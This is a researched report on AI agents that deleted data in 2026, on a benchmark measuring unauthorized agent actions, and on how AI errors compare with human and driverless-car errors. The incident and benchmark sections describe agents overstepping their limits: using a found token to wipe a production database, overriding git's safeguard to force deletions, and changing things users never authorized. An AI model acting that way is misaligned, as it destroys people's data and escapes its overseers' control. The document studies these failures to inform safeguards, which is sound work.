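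Railway's system accepted the command because the token was valid. It didn't require confirmation or check whether the volume belonged to the test system, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Railway also kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the most recent copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS got its data back two days later. Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the company recovered all of it.

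Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay for programs too.

Crane and Railway agree about the token and the command, but the evidence for why the agent acted is much weaker. When Crane asked, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had decided on its own to "fix" the mismatch. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A language model writes this kind of explanation afterward, and the explanation may not describe what led to the action.

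### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a copy of a project on a Windows computer. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had explicitly told it to change only the copy and leave the original alone.

The existing script couldn't update the copy, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed these links and erased the original files they led to.

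Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. The old copy accounted for 7,332 of them, and the developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The script also damaged the project's Git history (the record of earlier versions), and the developer had no current copy on another machine. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the history was unrecoverable. The agent reported that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

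All of this comes from the developer's account, and nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost. Programmers have long had to guard against the same hazard by making sure their deletion scripts don't follow links out of the folder they mean to delete.

### Lecture notes and a television series

On November 4, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. He recovered them from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

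Cross notes that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it got access to his files. The agent may have misread the request, used a faulty tool or had wider access than he intended. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent's apology, which blamed its own "carelessness", but the apology doesn't identify the cause. The deletion took less time than a lunch break, but its exact duration is unknown.

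The evidence is even weaker that an AI agent deleted a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the whole edited season weeks before its premiere on November 22.

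Mia Lindqvist, program director at the channel TV4, denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor", so the deletion may not have been an AI accident. She said the big problem was that the backup had failed. The raw footage survives, so the crew can re-edit the season, but TV4 has had to postpone it until next year. Neither side has said what anyone asked an agent to do, what it might have assumed or how long the deletion took.

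### Agents that do more than the user asked

Stories like these can't show how often agents overstep, because people don't report uneventful tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced a test called SABENCH that counts both the tasks where a model oversteps and those where it doesn't. The test gives a model one of 201 ordinary tasks in a simulated office with email, a calendar and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorized. A program then checks all the changes the model made and flags any the user hadn't authorized, even if the model completed the task.

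In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, as the researchers had told every model to do when a request was ambiguous. In another task, the user asks for a reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on a related internal ticket.

The researchers ran 11 models once on each task, and the models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on the 45 ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the others. Ambiguous tasks were 22% of the test but produced 57% of the runs with unauthorized changes, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many ambiguous tasks the researchers included. The models also overstepped about twice as often when items were connected, such as a series of meetings or a customer's email linked to a ticket.

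These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Completed the task | Made an unauthorized change | Acted on an ambiguous request without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

The last model in the table overstepped 4.7 times as often as the first but completed slightly more tasks, so a company that compared only completion rates would have preferred it. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident, ranked in the middle of the 11 models. Claude appears in most of the 2026 news stories about deleted files, but that may be because so many programmers use it.

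SABENCH measures whether an agent had permission to make a change, not whether the change did harm. An unnecessary comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer, and only about half of the runs with unauthorized changes affected anything outsiders could see. The models tested also date from early 2026, and newer ones may be more careful, as GPT-6 Astra was in OpenAI's own test.

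When the researchers told three models to confirm changes with the user first, unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the models' task completion rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A business might accept that tradeoff for commands that delete data but not for other commands.

### What speed changes

How much harm a mistake does depends partly on how quickly somebody stops it:

**damage before a stop = actions per minute × minutes to detect and stop × harm per action**

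Suppose a hospital closes one clinic for a day, and a clerk misreads the notice and starts canceling appointments at every clinic. A colleague notices after ten minutes. An AI agent that made the same mistake could cancel far more appointments in that time.

| | Clerk | Agent | Agent with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations per minute | 2 | 600 | 20 |
| Minutes to detect and stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
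| Wrong cancellations | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Harm per cancellation | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Damage before the stop | $1,000 | $300,000 | $10,000 |

Somebody would have to stop the agent within two seconds to keep its damage down to the clerk's $1,000. No person could do that reliably, so the hospital would do better to change another term. It could limit the agent's speed, as in the last column. It could also wait an hour before telling patients about a cancellation, so that staff could restore all 6,000 appointments at little cost. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly makes each deletion less harmful.

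The formula is less useful when one action does nearly all the damage. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a single command, so a speed limit would have made no difference. A hospital whose agent could delete the whole appointment database would need a safeguard on that command.

Computers could destroy data quickly long before AI agents existed. Claude Code's script erased about 468 live files per second, but it would have run just as fast if a human programmer had written it. The agent sped up the work before the deletion, because it wrote the script and ran it without a pause in which somebody might have read it.

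People can remove that pause themselves. In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, an engineer describes an agent that asked for approval before each command while cleaning up worktrees, which are separate working copies of a program's code. The engineer had stopped reading the requests because the agent had been reliable for weeks. Git, the software that manages the copies, normally refuses to delete one with unsaved changes, but the agent had added an option that overrides this. The engineer points out that a human colleague would have shown the list of copies first. The engineer now reads each command, which takes about ten extra seconds.

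### When one mistake becomes the basis for the next step

An error can also spread slowly if later work depends on it. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept going. In drug research, a wrong answer at this point can affect which evidence an agent looks at next and which molecules it recommends. Each later step may follow correctly from the ones before it, so a reviewer who checks only the latest step could miss the error.

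Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step. If it makes 50 unrelated bookings, it will get half a booking wrong on average, and the others will be fine. If it instead completes a 50-step research project in which every step relies on the ones before, the chance of no errors is

**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%**

That leaves a 39% chance that the final recommendation depends on at least one error. If a checker caught and corrected nine out of ten errors as they occurred, the chance would fall to about 5%. But the checker would need its own source of information, because one that read only the agent's notes would accept the same wrong answer about the molecule.

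The 39% is probably too pessimistic for most projects. Some errors don't affect the conclusion, and an agent may notice later that its results contradict each other and go back. But an early mistake can affect more steps in a longer project, so agents that can work alone for days need better checks than agents that work for minutes.

### New kinds of accident, or old ones made faster?

The deletions of 2026 don't fit the surprise claim well. It predicts harms that nobody listed, but people who run computer systems have known about these hazards for decades.

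| Accident | Familiar hazard | Standard precaution |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | One key can delete the live data along with its backups | Keep backups elsewhere and limit what each key can do |
| 48,218 project files | A deletion script follows links to other folders | Check for links and keep a copy on another machine |
| Baude's lecture notes | A program can change files it doesn't need | Give it access to one file and keep old versions |
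| *The Challenge Sverige* | A backup fails when someone needs it | Test the backup regularly |

Agents had also made very similar mistakes before. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, the user Saw_Moe reported that an agent had deleted an entire web app while trying to remove one folder. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex described a comparable accident and thought the folder's name had been lost when one program passed the command to another. Such accidents continued after PocketOS made headlines. In August, an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

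These cases support a different part of the surprise claim, that agents can act before people have time to step in. They also show people failing to take available precautions. Mallett reports that Crane blames the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. That is closer to the haste behind the 737 MAX than to the ozone hole.

The surprise claim still has some support, because the route to the harm was arguably new even if the harm was not. PocketOS hadn't realized that the token could delete a volume. Its engineers could easily have listed "someone deletes the database" as a risk, but probably not an agent that is working on a test system, finds a key and uses it to solve an unrelated problem. However, a separate backup protects the data from deletion by any route. Unlisted routes are therefore much less dangerous than unlisted kinds of harm, if people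 protect against the outcome.

The PocketOS case gives mixed support to the foresight claim. The agent could have checked what the volume contained before deleting it, and a more capable or more careful model might have done so. But the information was not hard to find or understand, and if the agent's later explanation is accurate, the model already had the general knowledge that deleting a volume is irreversible. Better prediction would prevent an accident like this only if the agent predicted the effects of an action before taking it.

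Unreported cases could change this picture. A missing database is easy to notice, but if an agent put one wrong figure into a budget or sent a customer an outdated price, the company might not find out for months, or might never connect the mistake with the agent. The published accidents may look familiar partly because people recognize familiar kinds of accidents most easily.

Even noticeable accidents often get little attention. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (2026) found three unconnected complaints on the product's public issue tracker between April 25 and May 8. Some complaints are mistaken. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly destroying unsaved work but later traced the problem to a tool they had built themselves and left running.

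The companies that supply agents have better evidence in their logs. They could sort the failures in a random sample of sessions, including near misses, and publish how many were of a new kind. If nearly all were mistaken deletions and misdirected emails, ordinary precautions would deal with most of the risk. If many were new, that would support the claim that agents fail in surprising ways more strongly than further reports of deleted databases would.

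## Do AI systems make the same kinds of mistakes as people?

Most past cases of unintended harm involve human error, so they help predict AI accidents only to the extent that AI systems make similar mistakes. The AI agents that deleted data in 2026 made mistakes that programmers have made for decades. But people recognize familiar mistakes most easily, so a better test is to give people and AI systems the same questions and compare their wrong answers.

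The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think AI systems make very different mistakes from people. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025), they point out that people have had centuries to design safeguards against human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, and surgical teams count their instruments and mark the limb they will operate on. These safeguards work because human errors are fairly predictable. People tend to err at the edges of their knowledge and when they are tired, and they often admit that they are unsure.

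They argue that a language model's errors occur almost at random across subjects, and that the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong. It might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. If so, records of human mistakes would include errors from fatigue, which AI never makes, and leave out errors that only AI would make.

Schneier and Sanders concede some similarities. Small changes in wording alter a model's answers, just as they alter people's answers to opinion polls. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people. One reader, Ray Dillinger, commented that models trained two years later would make different mistakes in different proportions. The essay is now almost two years old, and it offers examples rather than measurements.

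### Measuring whether two systems fail on the same cases

Two accurate systems agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared people with image-recognition software, therefore measures error consistency, the agreement beyond what the two accuracy rates alone would produce. "Agreement" here means that both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors are unrelated, then

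**expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)**

**error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Suppose a clerk and an AI agent each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a patient's message is urgent. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of messages. If they agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so the score is 0.5. A negative score would mean that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

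| Error consistency | Agreement | Both wrong, per 1,000 messages | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 10 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 55 | 90 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

When the score is high, the clerk's record is a better guide to the agent's mistakes, but the clerk is also less likely to catch them. If both sort every message and the hospital investigates only the disagreements, it will miss 10 of the agent's 100 mistakes at a score of 0 and 55 at a score of 0.5. Schneier and Sanders suggest building models that make more human-like mistakes, so that existing safeguards can catch them. That makes sense for a safeguard such as counting instruments, which targets one known mistake, but it would make a person's second opinion less effective.

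### Questions that fool people and models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When the question was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

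Irrelevant details affected people and models in similar ways. Both reasoned better about someone standing north of a city than north of a painting. Across 22 types of question, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly a small model, Gemma 4 12B, favored the right answer. A second group of people tended to repeat the same errors when the questions came up again, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them. Some of the errors are debatable, though, such as assuming that Ali is about to heat the stew.

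The stronger models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made. People got 71% of the questions right and Gemma got 61%, while DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%. The best models of late 2026 are stronger still.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people chose which of two events better explained how a short story ended. They were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. The second figure covers only about 17 questions and is slightly below chance. This suggests that these questions were misleading or had doubtful official answers, and people and models can both get such questions wrong without thinking alike.

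Logic problems allow a more specific comparison, because psychologists can predict which wrong answer people will give. Suppose either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Must Mary have an ace? About 60% of people say yes, because the king reminds them of the first possibility. But Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is true.

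*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 383 generated problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts a fallacy. Models with higher overall user ratings were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted fallacies (rank correlation 0.36). Changing the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies, as it often does in people.

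No people attempted these 383 problems, so the comparison relies on the theory's predictions of how people would answer. The models were also old, and those that reason before answering had little room to do so. One model still got 91.7% right, compared with an average of 40.6%, so the fallacies are not inevitable.

Richardson's team found stronger models more human-like, while Studdiford and Lupyan found them less so. Both findings can be true because the two studies measured different things. A model that makes very few mistakes will rarely fail where people fail, even if most of the mistakes it does make are typical of people.

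### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared which puzzles people and models got wrong and what kinds of mistakes they made. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, a forerunner of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

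For each wrong answer, the researchers took a short computer program that solves the puzzle and had a language model suggest small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer. Such a program is a guess at the mistaken rule the person or model followed. The method could explain 49% of people's wrong answers and between 51% and 63% of the models'.

In one puzzle, the solver has to color the least common shape red. In the first two examples, that shape happens to be the rightmost one, and many people colored the rightmost shape in the test. Using the wrong feature like this was the most common mistake for both people and models, accounting for 45% of people's explained errors and 43% to 64% of the models'. Both also settled for rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples.

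The researchers then trained programs called classifiers to tell human errors from model errors. Given one of each on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly told them apart 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result depended on how good the model was. People solved about 60% of the puzzles on a single attempt.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Errors correctly told apart from people's |
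|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low and medium effort | 25% and 51% | 68% to 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 57% to 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 58% to 61% |

The classifiers did not reliably do better than guessing for the two setups that beat people, but this comparison used only 56 puzzles and could have missed a modest difference. The clues were also weak. Models more often added needless arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often skipped a single coloring step.

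However, people and models had trouble with different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. If the same is true in a hospital, someone might correctly infer from records of clerks' mistakes that an agent will sometimes judge urgency by the wrong detail, such as a message's tone instead of the symptoms it describes. But those records would be a poor guide to which patients' messages the agent will misjudge.

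The study doesn't refute Schneier and Sanders. Its method can explain only wrong answers that a few changes to the correct program would produce. The bizarre errors that worry them are probably mostly in the half of wrong answers that the method can't explain, which the classifiers were not given.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

Schneier and Sanders also describe AI errors as inconsistent, and Hägele and colleagues measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by splitting errors into consistent bias and inconsistent variance:

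**error = bias² + variance**

In a simple version, each run scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the bias on a question is the share of wrong runs. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time overall on yes-or-no questions.

| | Wrong in 20% of runs on every question | Always wrong on the same 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0 |
| Share of error from variance | 80% | 0% |
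| Error rate if 11 runs vote on each answer | About 1% | 20% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were still less consistent, though about as accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible, in which case the result might reflect the questions more than the models.

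On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent, and possibly less, though the trend was noisy. The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that consistency stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. RobertM also criticizes the paper for calling the share of error due to variance "incoherence", since a model that almost never fails would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random. A reply on behalf of the researchers agreed that the word caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications.

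Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers don't think any of them rewarded the wrong goal. An agent trained toward a badly chosen goal would probably make the same mistake every time. The tasks also left out actions that can't be undone, which are one of the main difficulties of real work. A hospital can ask a model 11 times whether a message is urgent and take the most common answer, but if an agent deletes a database, running the agent again won't restore it.

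Voting can also make a consistent mistake look certain, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows mathematically. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 60% of runs, a majority vote of 11 runs will be wrong 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 runs about 98% of the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined 23,170 judgments by language models and found that 60% of the errors were on items the model had answered consistently, so checking for consistency would have missed them. Consistent answers were still far more likely to be right than inconsistent ones.

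### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A hospital could instead get a second opinion from another company's model. This works less well if the two models have correlated errors, meaning they tend to go wrong on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have matched 33% of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

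Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So a hospital that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones should expect fewer mistakes, but both models may make a larger share of the remaining mistakes in common.

Kim's team also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Presumably some were weak applicants whom any careful recruiter would have rejected, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

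The evidence for newer models is more limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 71% of the time, against an expected 38%. For the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 50% and 27%, but they came from only 12 questions, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

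Forecasts seem to show an even stronger link. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so errors can correlate simply because the outcomes are the same for everyone. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception. The human figures also come from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions.

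### How much agreement should we expect?

Kim's result also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose two models each get 98% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each is right 79% of the time overall, so if their errors were unrelated across all questions, they would both be wrong on 4.4% of them. If their errors were unrelated only among questions of equal difficulty, they would both be wrong on 8%, because both models do worse on the hard questions.

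*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the same two collections of answers, accounting for the difficulty of the questions. Most of the correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the original study.

The researchers warn against concluding that the models are independent. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them missed counted as hard, and the models looked independent. When they added other companies' models, the correlation reappeared. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

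In the larger collection, models with the same developer or origins tended to resemble each other in ways that subject matter didn't explain, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the correlation there is real. They can't tell whether any of the correlation in the smaller collection is real.

When two models misread a patient's urgent message, the reason matters for choosing a remedy, even though it makes no difference to that patient. If some messages are hard for every language model, adding a second model won't help much. Adding a person might help more, since LeGris and colleagues found that a model's difficulties were more like other models' than like people's.

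### A thousand copies and a thousand clerks

Copies of one model can share even more errors than different models do. In an invented example, 1,000 clinics all receive the same unusual notice each day, such as a drug recall, and whoever reads it at each clinic has a 1% chance of dangerously misunderstanding it. A regional team can correct up to 30 mistakes a day before they hurt anyone. The readers are either clerks whose errors are unrelated or copies of an agent that always succeed or fail together.

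| | 1,000 clerks | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no mistakes | 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of a day with more than 30 mistakes | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Mistakes on the worst day of a typical year | About 20 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes left uncorrected per year | Almost none | About 3,500 |

The clerks' record would give the right average error rate for the agents, but nearly all the harm would come from the three or four days a year when every copy of the agent failed. A three-month trial would have about a 40% chance of including no such day, in which case the agents would look perfect.

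Errors don't have to match exactly to cause this problem. If *n* readers each have a chance *p* of making a mistake, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, the standard deviation of the daily total is

**√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))**

If 1,000 readers each have a 1% chance of error, the standard deviation of the total number of mistakes is about 3 when the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0 and about 100 when *r* is 1. An *r* of 0.1 raises it to 32, ten times its value when errors are uncorrelated.

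The mistakes of real clerks and real agents are neither fully independent nor identical. A badly worded notice will mislead many clerks at once, especially if they had the same training. Copies of a model don't always act alike. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model Mehta tested, followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question.

Bias and variance affect how many copies of a model fail at once. Both imaginary models are wrong 20% of the time, but 1,000 copies of the first would give about 200 wrong answers to every question, while 1,000 copies of the second would all be right on four questions out of five and all be wrong on the other. The *Hot Mess* results are therefore mildly reassuring about long, difficult tasks, where copies would be less likely to fail in the same way. They are less reassuring about easy tasks, where larger models made fewer but more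 consistent errors.

Shared errors can also be easier to notice and correct. A thousand mistakes on one morning are hard to miss, and the supplier can fix every copy with one update, whereas ten scattered mistakes a day might continue for years. If the agents at ten clinics handled each notice an hour before the rest, staff could also catch a shared misunderstanding while it affected ten clinics instead of 1,000.

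## What do self-driving cars show about human precedents?

People and AI systems drive on the same streets, and the authorities require crash reports for both. In 2015, someone predicting how safe driverless cars would be might have started from the human crash rate. Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to show how accurate that prediction would have been.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts and intervals follow from Waymo's published figures.

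| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflated | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

Even at the top of each interval, Waymo's rate is at least 77% below the human rate. Predicting Waymo's injury crashes from the human record would have overstated their number by a factor of more than five.

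### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Matching locations matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56.

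The company also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, which raises the figure by almost half. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

The match is imperfect because it doesn't account for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* argues that a comparison with new cars would be more useful. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo made that comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). So newer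 cars explain little of the gap. There is no good comparison with sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive.

Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covers 56.7 million miles. But outsiders can check the crash counts, because companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS counted every crash serious enough for a police report, including those without injuries, so its smaller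 figure doesn't contradict Waymo's.

### Different crashes

The human record would also have been a poor guide to which crashes remained. These are injury crashes over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
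| Vehicle and cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but would make up about one in six for human drivers. The Waymo figure includes crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which a person drove into the back of a Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers every company that reports driverless crashes, reports similar results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

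Some of the remaining accidents involve hazards that drivers have long known about. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo reported that the injuries were minor.

### Why deaths take longer to measure

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate of fatal crashes at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.25, human drivers would average about 3.4 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of one or no fatal crashes over that distance.

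The distance needed to show that a fleet is safer is

**miles needed = human crashes needed for a clear result / human crashes per mile**

Suppose driverless cars have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, researchers need to observe them over a distance in which human drivers would have about 7.2 crashes. Detecting a smaller improvement takes a longer distance.

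| True reduction in crashes | Human crashes needed | Miles needed for injuries | Miles needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.2 | 1.9 million | 580 million |
| 50% | 25 | 6.6 million | 2 billion |
| 20% | 180 | 48 million | 14 billion |

Fatal crashes are about 300 times rarer than injury crashes, so it takes about 300 times as many miles to observe the same number of them. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, but it counts them with serious injuries.

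The company has tried to get around this by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal human mistakes. But every case began with a human mistake, so the test couldn't show what new mistakes the software might make.

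### Failures that crash records did not suggest

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over, as a car normally should after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. Human crash records would have given engineers reason to test how the car handles hitting a pedestrian, but probably not how it responds when someone is trapped underneath.

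On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. A photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late. Each request was sensible, but human drivers don't all rely on the same remote staff when traffic lights fail. Crash statistics also leave out blocked streets unless someone crashes.

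Waymo's school bus recall involved two software features that interacted badly. The software was already designed to avoid blocking buses, and an August 2025 update changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

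Both human drivers and self-driving cars have passed school buses illegally. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped and requested help from a remote worker to determine whether a school bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

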